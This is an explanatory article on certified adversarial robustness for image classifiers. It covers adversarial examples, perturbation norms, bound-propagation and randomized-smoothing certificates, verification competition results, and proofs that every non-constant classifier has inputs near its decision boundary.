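# Certified adversarial robustness: what certificates for single inputs prove about a whole model

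## What does a robustness certificate guarantee?

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer for one input will not change if someone alters that input by up to a stated amount. Some certificates are strict proofs, while others have a small, stated chance of being wrong. Interest in them grew in the late 2010s, after stronger attacks had defeated most of the simpler defences against manipulated inputs. Most of the work is on image classifiers.

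### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x and computes a score for each class. Its answer, F(x), is the class with the highest score. For an image, the input is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, usually between 0 and 1. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 numbers.

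Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it. They found one for every picture and every network they tried, and the changes were too small to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The opening illustration in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly, next to one that looks the same to people but gets a different label.

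Random noise lowers a model's accuracy far less than a perturbation found by search. In one comparison on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left about half the digits correctly classified, although a person could hardly read them. Adversarial examples occupy small pockets of the input space, and random samples around an image rarely land in one.

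### Measuring a small change

A norm assigns a single size to a change across the whole list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation size ε is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make, measured in the chosen norm.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an ℓ∞ example with ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Changing each number in the picture by about that much was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave it. For ℓ2, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by all 255 steps of brightness, or 1,000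 pixels by 8 steps each.

The two norms allow different changes. With ε = 2/255 in ℓ∞, an attacker may change all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by two steps each, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.43. A change of the same ℓ2 length to a single number would move it by about 110 steps, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. So a certificate means little without both the norm and ε. Neither norm suits every harmless change, since even a slight rotation of a photograph alters a great many pixels at once.

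### Decision boundary, margin and local robustness

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. The margin at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up, and it is zero on the boundary. Margin is measured in units of score, while distance to the boundary is measured in units of input. An input with a large margin can still be close to the boundary if the scores change quickly.

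For a linear classifier with two classes, the conversion is exact. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a toy example in which the input is a single number. Izza and Marques-Silva fitted a classifier to five training points, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. It predicts class 1 when 0.932x − 0.647 is at least zero, so the decision boundary is at about x = 0.6946. The classifier gets all five points right, but the point 1.0 is about 0.305 from the boundary, while the point 0.7 is only about 0.0054 from it.

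Local robustness at an input x, for a perturbation size ε, is the condition

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

A classifier is locally robust at a fixed input x if every input within ε of x gets the same answer as x. This condition covers only the neighbours of x, so a classifier can meet it at one input and fail it at another. At ε = 0.1, for example, the toy classifier is locally robust at 1.0 but not at 0.7. Requiring the condition to hold at every x would be a version of global robustness. No classifier that gives more than one answer on a connected input space can meet that requirement, because some inputs lie right beside the decision boundary.

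Even a neighbourhood that is a very small part of the input space can hold more pictures than anyone could test. Within 2/255 of a CIFAR-10 picture, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to five values in an 8-bit file, which allows as many as 5 to the power 3,072 pictures, a number with 2,148 digits. A certificate therefore has to come from reasoning about the network's function, for instance by proving a lower bound on the margin across the whole neighbourhood. The certified radius r is the distance out to which the reasoning holds. At the point 1.0 in the toy case, a method could certify any r below about 0.305, though a conservative method might certify only a much smaller radius.

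### Failed attacks, correct answers and claims about a model

An attacker may search the neighbourhood of an input and find nothing that changes the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that this shows only that this particular attack failed, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked safe on such evidence.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench* that a failed search for adversarial examples does not prove that none exist. They trained 26 small networks on artificial data to give wrong answers at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else nearby. They then ran a strong attack with 1,000 random restarts and 5,000 steps, followed by a second suite of attacks, and kept only the 206 planted adversarial examples that every attack had missed. In the two networks where they measured it, the planted points lay on average less than a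 thousandth from the decision boundary, inside neighbourhoods with ε of 0.5 and 0.2. Because the networks were designed to make these examples hard to find, the count does not estimate how often attacks miss adversarial examples in ordinary networks.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, regardless of which answer is correct. In the extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class for everything gets a certificate for every input but has very low accuracy. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified if it lies deep enough inside the wrong class. Some definitions do require correctness. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, compare the score of the true class with every other score, so a misclassified input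 fails. This test works on a labelled test set, but not on new inputs in use, because they have no labels.

A model can be robust at every certified input without being robust everywhere. At ε = 0.005 the toy classifier is locally robust at all five of its training points, but at x = 0.6946 it is not robust for any useful ε. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from cases like this that verdicts of robustness based on sampled inputs are in error, and that efforts at certification are futile. That goes too far as a claim about individual certificates. If ε is below 0.0054, the proof at 0.7 is valid despite the failure at 0.6946, because it covers only inputs within ε of 0.7. Their objection does apply to anyone who treats the five certificates as proof that the whole classifier is robust.

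### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and an ε and tries to decide whether local robustness holds. It either certifies the input, shows that it is vulnerable by producing an adversarial example, or leaves it undecided. The scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) award ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for a timeout or an "unknown", and deduct 150 for a wrong verdict.

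Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every input it certifies is locally robust, and complete if it certifies every locally robust input. Soundness makes the certificate worth having. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, as their example shows. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, because it cannot find one where none exists. It is also unsound, because it can miss adversarial examples that do exist, as the 206 planted points show.

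Practical verifiers are usually sound but conservative, so they sometimes fail to certify an input that is robust. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, trace this to over-approximation, in which the method computes a set of possible outputs larger than the real one, and the extra outputs may fall in another class. When such a method declines to certify an input, the input may or may not be robust. When a complete verifier declines, an adversarial example exists, but complete verification is NP-complete, so the verifier may run out of time on a large network before reaching an answer. Probabilistic verifiers also have a small chance, say 0.1%, of certifying an input that is not robust. That chance comes from the method's random draws and does not depend on how common the input is.

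These guarantees assume that the verifier is implemented correctly, and verifiers have bugs. Zhou and colleagues found one network on which two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each had a mode that certified all nine inputs with planted adversarial examples. Both relied on a shared library that assumed, without warning, that two settings of a pooling layer were equal. The developers have since fixed the bug. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which solved 2,637.

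A proof may also not hold for the network that actually runs, because proofs concern exact arithmetic and computers round. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which can come out as 0 or 1 depending on the order of the operations. They used such effects to build networks that are robust in theory but change their behaviour in a chosen computing environment. This requires an adversary who can influence the network's design. Even without such an adversary, rounding matters for points extremely close to the boundary, where the competition's organisers concede that whether a counterexample counts can depend on numerical details.

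### Certified accuracy

The usual summary of many certificates is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at a given ε. Ladner and colleagues counted these inputs for image networks trained to be certifiable, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows their CIFAR-10 networks, with ε in the ℓ∞ norm; the last column is the sum of the two before it.

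| Network | ε | Correct | Correct and certified | Undecided | Certified plus undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

In the first row, the network classified 8,354 pictures correctly, and the verifier certified 6,604 of them. Of the remaining 1,750, up to 658 are undecided, and the verifier found adversarial examples for the rest. The true share of test pictures that are both correctly classified and locally robust is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wider network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the ranges overlap, so the wider network could be the more robust of the two. Certified accuracy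 depends on the strength of the verifier and how long it runs, as well as on the network.

The share of inputs that can be certified also depends on the random seed used in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and tried to certify the same 100 test inputs on each. The networks' accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of inputs certified at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

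Le and Cao then split the 100 inputs into two halves to test whether networks with more certificates than other networks on one half also had more on the other half. For the digits they did, with a correlation of at least 0.966 at every ε tested. For pictures of the Martian surface, where the task is to spot frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. Chance could account for a good part of that drop, since each half had fifty pictures and the differences between the Mars networks were smaller to begin with.

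A certificate for an input in the first half holds whatever the results on the second half, because it covers only that input and its neighbourhood. But people who quote a certified accuracy usually want to say something about the network, which will also be run on other inputs. What do many such certificates imply about the inputs that nobody has checked?

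## How is a single input certified?

Conclusions about unchecked inputs depend partly on what a verifier has proved about the checked ones. Researchers use two main families of methods to certify a single input. Bound propagation gives strict proofs by calculating limits on a network's scores over the whole neighbourhood of the input. Randomized smoothing gives probabilistic certificates by running a classifier on many noisy copies of the input and counting the answers.

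### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two hidden neurons, z1 and z2. Each applies the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

output = z1 + z2

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses this network as its running example. Suppose the network assigns an input to class A when the output is above 1 and to class B otherwise, so the margin of class A is the output minus 1. Let ε be 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so an attacker may change x1 and x2 by up to 0.1 each.

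At the input (0.8, 0.2) the output is 1.6 and the answer is A. The attacker can reach any point with x1 between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval bound propagation pushes this box through the network one step at a time:

1. The sum x1 + x2 is smallest when both inputs are smallest, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. The difference x1 − x2 is smallest when x1 is smallest and x2 is largest, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.8.
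3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.
4. The output lies between 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0.

The margin is at least 0.2 everywhere in the box, so the model answers A at every point in it and the verifier certifies the input. With more than two classes, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin against each other class and certifies the input only if all these bounds are positive.

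The same steps fail at (0.65, 0.35), where the output is 1.3. The sum again lies between 0.8 and 1.2, but the difference now lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the output bounds are 0.9 and 1.7. Since 0.9 is below 1, the method can't certify the input. But the input is robust, because both neurons stay positive throughout the box, so the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which ranges from 1.1 to 1.5.

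Interval bounds miss this because they treat z1 and z2 as independent. An output of 0.9 would need x2 to be 0.25 in the sum and 0.45 in the difference at the same time. On this network, the method can certify only radii below half the distance to the decision boundary. At (0.65, 0.35), it can certify any radius below 0.075, while the boundary is 0.15 away. At (0.8, 0.2), the limit is 0.15 and the boundary is 0.3 away. In a deep network, looseness in each layer's bounds carries over into the next layer's bounds.

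### Linear relaxation

A verifier can avoid much of this loss by carrying formulas in x1 and x2 through the layers, instead of only numbers as interval bounds do. At (0.65, 0.35), this gives the exact formula 2·x1, which is enough to certify the input. The method is exact here because both neurons are stable, meaning that the input to each ReLU keeps the same sign across the whole box. An unstable neuron's input range includes zero, where ReLU bends, so no single linear formula describes the neuron across the whole box.

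At the input (0.61, 0.51), the network's output is 1.22. One neuron is unstable there because x1 − x2 runs from −0.1 to 0.3 within the box. The usual remedy is to replace the bent line of the ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. The two lower sides are z2 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ x1 − x2, and the upper side joins the two ends of the bent line, which gives z2 ≤ 0.75·(x1 − x2 + 0.1). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why a proof about this enlarged set carries over to the real network. The triangle contains every value the neuron can take, and the linear steps that follow preserve this containment, so if every output in the enlarged set has a positive margin, every real output does too.

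Many verifiers simplify further by replacing the two lower sides with one line, z2 ≥ s·(x1 − x2), which is valid for any slope s between 0 and 1. The choice of slope can determine whether the input is certified. With s = 0.75, the output is at least 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2, whose smallest value in the box is 0.995. This is well above the 0.92 that interval bounds give, but just short of 1. With s = 1, the output is at least 2·x1, which is never below 1.02, so the input is certified. α-CROWN, a component of the competition-winning verifier α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

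Zonotopes, another way to carry formulas, are shapes that record how each neuron depends on the inputs, with one extra error term for each unstable neuron. Athavale and colleagues use them to push the unit square through the little network and get output bounds of 0 and 3, where the true range is 0 to 2. They focus mainly on zonotopes that track pairs of inputs, which can support claims about a whole network.

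### Complete verification by branching

On larger networks there may be no choice of slopes that is tight enough. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases, a procedure known as branch and bound. Suppose that a verifier had stopped at the bound of 0.995 for (0.61, 0.51). It could split on the unstable neuron:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the output is 2·x1, which is at least 1.02.
- If x1 < x2, then z2 is zero and the output is x1 + x2. Since x2 is larger than x1, and x1 is at least 0.51, the output is above 1.02.

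The two cases cover the whole box, so the input is certified. The second case depends on using the condition x1 < x2, because x1 + x2 can be as low as 0.92 over the full box. The β-CROWN component of the same verifier builds such conditions into its bounds.

The same split shows that no sound method can certify the input (0.55, 0.45), whose output is 1.1. Where x1 ≥ x2, the output is 2·x1, which falls to 0.9 when x1 is 0.45. The point (0.45, 0.45) is in the box and gets class B, so it is an adversarial example.

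Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so a hundred of them can produce more than 10³⁰ cases. Verifiers rarely check every case, because a tight enough bound after a few splits settles all the remaining cases on that branch. Even so, the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Ladner and colleagues' results give some idea of when branching is worthwhile. One entrant, the deliberately minimal SuperSimple, searches for an adversarial example, then tries linear relaxations, and then stops. On networks that classify malware, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, despite running without a graphics processor. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The CIFAR-100 test excluded images that a basic linear relaxation could certify, so it shows what the stronger methods add on hard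 inputs but gives little evidence of how common those inputs are.

### What a missing certificate means

The table collects the four inputs. All four get answer A, and ε is 0.1 throughout.

| Input | Interval bounds on output | True range of output | Distance to boundary (ℓ∞) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.2 to 2.0 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 0.30 | Robust; interval bounds certify it |
| (0.65, 0.35) | 0.9 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.15 | Robust; needs linear formulas |
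| (0.61, 0.51) | 0.92 to 1.62 | 1.02 to 1.42 | 0.11 | Robust; needs a good slope or a split |
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.8 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.05 | Vulnerable |

Interval bounds fail to certify the last three inputs. (0.55, 0.45) is too close to the decision boundary, while for the other two the bound is too loose. You can't tell which reason applies from the missing certificate alone.

On real networks the ambiguity can be large. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only to resist attacks. At ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the network classified 73.26% of test images correctly under a strong set of attacks. A verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified 1.2% of the first 500 images. The share of images on which this network is robust could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

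A developer can narrow the gap by training the network to be easy to verify. In certified training, the quantity being minimized includes bounds from a relaxation, so the network learns weights that make those bounds tight. Plain intervals give the loosest bounds but have tended to work best for this, which De Palma attributes to their smoothness. A second network with the same architecture was trained this way, with the first as its teacher. It withstood the attacks on 70.71% of images, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 81.55%, against 88.23% for the teacher. The second network did slightly worse than the first under attack, but the verifier can prove most of its resistance.

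Changing the verifier can help too. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) combined two incomplete verifiers on a network for handwritten digits. The slower one, which solves a tighter relaxation, certified 22% of the inputs alone. When the faster one went first and passed on only the inputs it could not certify, the pair certified 36% and the running time fell from 156 minutes to 72. In theory, the tighter method should have certified everything the looser one did, but on some inputs its calculation never converged. At most 48% of the inputs could have been robust, so the pair left up to 12% undecided.

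### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow the calculation inside the network, which restricts the networks it can handle. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the classifier, so it works with almost any design.

Start with any classifier F, called the base classifier. Add noise to the input x by drawing a separate random number for each entry from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and ask F for its answer. The smoothed classifier G returns the class that F is most likely to give under this noise:

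G(x) = the class c for which the probability that F(x + noise) = c is highest.

Let pA be the probability of that class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that G gives the same answer at every point within an ℓ2 distance of x smaller than

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker could use up that distance by changing one number in a picture by 163 of its 255 brightness steps. The noise is far larger than the radius, with a typical ℓ2 length of about 28 at σ = 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers.

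The formula holds because a small shift of the input leaves most of the noise cloud where it was. When an attacker moves x by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. The worst base classifier for the defender is one in which class A ends at a flat wall, at right angles to the direction of the move, with a share pA of the cloud on A's side. The wall then stands at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from the centre of the cloud. A move of length d towards it reduces the probability of A to

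Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other arrangement of the classes makes this probability fall further. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). Class A remains the most likely class as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ. Solving for d gives the formula. In the example, both probabilities would reach 0.5 at a distance of 0.64.

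Since flat-wall classifiers are possible, proving a larger radius takes more than pA and pB, such as extra information about nearby points. In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2022), Cullen, Montague and colleagues looked for a neighbour whose certified ball enclosed the ball around the original input. The original input's certified radius then grows to its distance from the edge of the larger ball. This enlarged more than 80% of the certificates on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, by about 5% on average.

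The certified radius shrinks as the probabilities of the two leading classes, pA and pB, get closer. With σ = 0.5 and only two classes, the radius is 0.13 when pA is 0.6 and about 0.01 when pA is 0.51. On the decision boundary of G, pA equals pB and the radius is zero. Smoothing may move or straighten the boundary, but inputs next to it still have no useful certificate.

### Sampling limits and the cost of smoothing

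Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network, so the method runs F on many noisy copies of the input, counts the answers and computes a lower confidence bound for pA. The bound has a chosen probability, at most δ, of being too high because of sampling error. The method can then use one minus the bound as an upper bound for pB. If 9,000 out of 10,000 copies get answer A and δ is 0.001, the lower bound for pA is about 0.89, and the radius in the example drops from 0.64 to about 0.61.

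Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound for pA is only δ^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and δ = 0.001, that is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. For 10,000 copies, the usual number in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the maximum is about 3.2σ, so using ten times as many copies raises it by less than a fifth. The maximum radius grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but more noise also makes the input harder to recognise. Using a single noise level for every input therefore requires a compromise between small and large radii, which *Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids by letting the level vary from input to input.

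The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier G, not to the base classifier F. A company that certified G but deployed F, because F takes thousands of times less compute to run, would have no guarantee.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. A common approach is to place a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) did this for ImageNet, a large, standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate by itself. On unattacked images, the most accurate smoothed version reached 70%, 60% and 48% at three noise levels.

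### Current records and scale

The next table repeats the better CIFAR-10 result at each ε and adds recent results for larger image datasets. All come from bound propagation with branching. Each row describes a single network, except the ImageNet row, which is an average over six trained networks.

| Images | ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time limit per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
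| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 1,000 s | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1,000 s | Ladner and colleagues |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 1,000 s | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% | 600 s | De Palma |

These are among the best results for ordinary ReLU networks. De Palma notes that networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast their scores can change, do better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, certified accuracy is low partly because the networks misclassify more than 70% of the unaltered images.

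Verification time is a serious constraint. Ladner and colleagues tried to verify 60,000 image properties across six networks, and 2,994 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit. Those 2,994 attempts alone took about 35 days of computing. By contrast, α,β-CROWN usually needed less than three seconds per property on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each.

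The annual verification competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 sets, with a total of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

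The 94% describes this set of problems, not how often networks in general can be certified. The problems involve power grids and aircraft controllers as well as images, and their designers often filtered out trivial or hopeless ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 image problems chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. On 45 traffic-sign problems, where the networks use only +1 and −1 as weights, it found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

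A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, within time limits that averaged 20 minutes. Some of those properties let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves far fewer unstable neurons than a change to the whole picture. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 properties at ε = 1/255, with a time limit of 100 seconds per property. Another tool, ACT, certified all 200, but any false certificates would probably have gone undetected, because the benchmark's designers had already removed images on which an attack succeeded. ACT had ten incorrect or unsupported results on other problems.

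Smoothing works on much larger networks. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a noise-removing model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and certifies each image from 10,000 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) retrained the classifier that receives the denoised images. This set new records for certified accuracy, with gains of 2.7 percentage points at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and 3.8 points at a radius of 1.00.

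The ℓ2 radii from smoothing are hard to compare with the ℓ∞ figures in the table. An ℓ2 ball of radius r contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64 also covers changes of up to 2.9/255 in every value at once. For a full-size ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, the same radius covers changes of only 0.4/255, less than one brightness level.

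## Why do some inputs always lie near a decision boundary, and how many?

No method, including bound propagation and smoothing, can give a useful certificate to an input right beside a decision boundary, because the classifier's answer changes nearby. A short proof shows that every classifier with more than one answer has such inputs. Their number is harder to determine, and depends on which inputs the classifier receives and how its developers trained it.

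### Proof that such inputs exist

Take a classifier F on images whose numbers lie between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives answer A to an image a and some other answer to an image b. Now blend one image into the other:

z(t) = a + t·(b − a), with t going from 0 to 1.

Every blend is also an image with numbers between 0 and 1, so F assigns it an answer. F's answer is A at the start of the line and something else at the end, so it first switches at some point z*. For any ε above zero, the part of the line within ε of z* contains both an image with answer A and an image with a different answer, so F is not locally robust at z*.

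A single switch in the model's answer at z* rules out local robustness throughout the ball of radius ε around z*. Any image closer than ε to z* has a neighbourhood that includes z* and a little space around it, so the neighbourhood contains inputs that get different answers.

Izza and Marques-Silva use this line argument to prove that no such classifier is globally robust, meaning locally robust at every input for one fixed ε. Counting steps also proves it. With ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 2 brightness levels per step. No value has to change by more than 255 levels, so the attacker can turn any CIFAR-10 picture into any other in at most 128 steps. If F were locally robust at every picture, no step could change its answer, so F would give a frog and a truck the same label.

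The proof requires that the classifier is not constant and that the input space is connected, so that small steps lead from any input to any other. Every point in that space counts as an input, including blends of images that no camera would record. The proof assumes nothing about networks, training or the number of dimensions, so it also applies to a perfect classifier, or to a person labeling images in which a frog gradually turns into a truck. Since even a perfect classifier must change its label somewhere, a failure of local robustness at such a blend is not a mistake by the classifier.

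The argument changes slightly for stored data, because its values are discrete. The smallest change to an 8-bit image is 1/255. If ε is smaller than that, no other image is within reach, so every classifier is trivially robust at every image. Once ε is at least 1/255, the walk from a to b is possible again and the proof holds. For categorical inputs, such as the answers on a form, the natural distance is the number of entries changed, so ε must be at least 1. Izza and Marques-Silva allowed exactly one change in their experiments on networks with discrete inputs and found non-robust inputs in every experiment.

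### When the boundary misses the data

However, the inputs that matter, called admissible inputs, can all lie away from a decision boundary if they don't form a connected space. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies artificial data with two classes, each a sphere, which are concentric and have radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier that checks whether an input's norm is below 1.15 has its decision boundary in the gap between the spheres. It is locally robust at every admissible input for any ε below 0.15, although it is not robust at some blends in the gap, as the proof requires.

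The gap between classes needed for local robustness at every admissible input depends on where the attacker can move an input. If the attacker can move it by at most ε and only to another admissible input, a gap of more than ε is enough, because any classifier that labels all admissible inputs correctly is then locally robust at each of them. If the attacker can move it to any point within ε, a gap of more than 2ε is enough. The classifier can then give each point the class of the nearest admissible input. After a move of at most ε, the original input is still within ε, while every admissible input of another class is more than ε away.

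In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) define robustness risk as the probability that a random input has a violation within the allowed distance. If a violation means that the perturbed input does not get the original's correct label, the risk is the probability that an input is misclassified plus the probability that it is correctly classified but too close to the boundary. If a violation means only that the answer changes, the risk can in principle be zero, provided that the boundary stays far enough from the input distribution, though they say this is impractical for typical networks.

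### Does the proof make certification futile?

The toy classifier described earlier is robust at all five training points for small ε, but not at its boundary, 0.6946. Izza and Marques-Silva base their claim that certification is futile on the general proof that every non-constant classifier has such a point.

Their target is a definition from Cohen and colleagues, the developers of the smoothing certificate described earlier. It calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within some set around it. Izza and Marques-Silva turn this into a condition with the same ε for every input. But the definition lets the set vary from input to input, and the difference matters:

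- Fixed size: there is one ε above zero such that, for every x, F is constant within ε of x.
- Own radius: for every x, there is a radius r(x), possibly zero, such that F is constant within r(x) of x.

The proof refutes the first statement. The second is true of every classifier, and its usefulness depends on how large the radii are. For the toy classifier, a perfect verifier could certify any radius below |x − 0.6946|. This bound is about 0.69 at x = 0 and 0.29 at x = 0.4, and it is zero only at x = 0.6946. Smoothing certificates also give a separate radius for each input.

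So the futility claim is wrong about certificates that state a radius for each input. It is right about any promise of a fixed ε everywhere, which the phrase "certifiably robust classifier" can suggest. Izza and Marques-Silva are also right that a radius of zero guarantees nothing. They still see a use for verifiers, which can find the features that are enough to explain an answer by fixing some features of an input and searching for adversarial examples that change only the others.

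They also object to the reply that only likely inputs matter, because researchers have to infer the input distribution from a tiny fraction of the space and an unlikely input is still possible. Both objections are fair, but how much they matter depends on what the attacker controls. If ordinary use supplies the original input and the attacker can only alter it by up to ε, the relevant risk is the share of ordinary inputs near the boundary. An attacker who can submit any input can start with one at the boundary.

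If the toy classifier's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the inputs within 0.005 of the boundary make up 1% of the total, and those within 0.1 make up 20%. Doubling ε doubles the share. But when inputs have many dimensions, as images do, the share can be large even for a tiny ε.

### Concentration of measure

Suppose each input is a list of numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. The mass of a set is the probability that a random input falls in it, so the set of misclassified inputs (the error set) has mass 0.01.

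The defender does best when all the errors lie on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the classifier might be wrong exactly when the first number is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. An attacker who can move inputs by an ℓ2 distance ε can then reach an error from any input whose first number is above 2.33 − ε. If ε = 2.33, that includes every input whose first number is positive, or half of all inputs. If ε = 4.66, it includes 99% of them.

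Every other arrangement is at least as bad. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s. If the error set has mass m, the share of inputs within ε of it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε),

where Φ is the same function as in the smoothing formula. In smoothing, the flat wall was the worst case for the defender, because the question there was how far a fixed move could shift the odds. Here it is the best case, because a set with a flat wall has the fewest inputs just outside it.

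A distance of 2.33 is small compared with the length of a typical input. A picture in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. A list of 784 of these random numbers typically has a norm of about 28, the square root of 784, so 2.33 is about 8% of its length. With 150,528 numbers, as in a full-size ImageNet picture, the typical norm is about 388, and 2.33 is 0.6% of it. The percentage falls because inputs get longer as dimensions are added, while the formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

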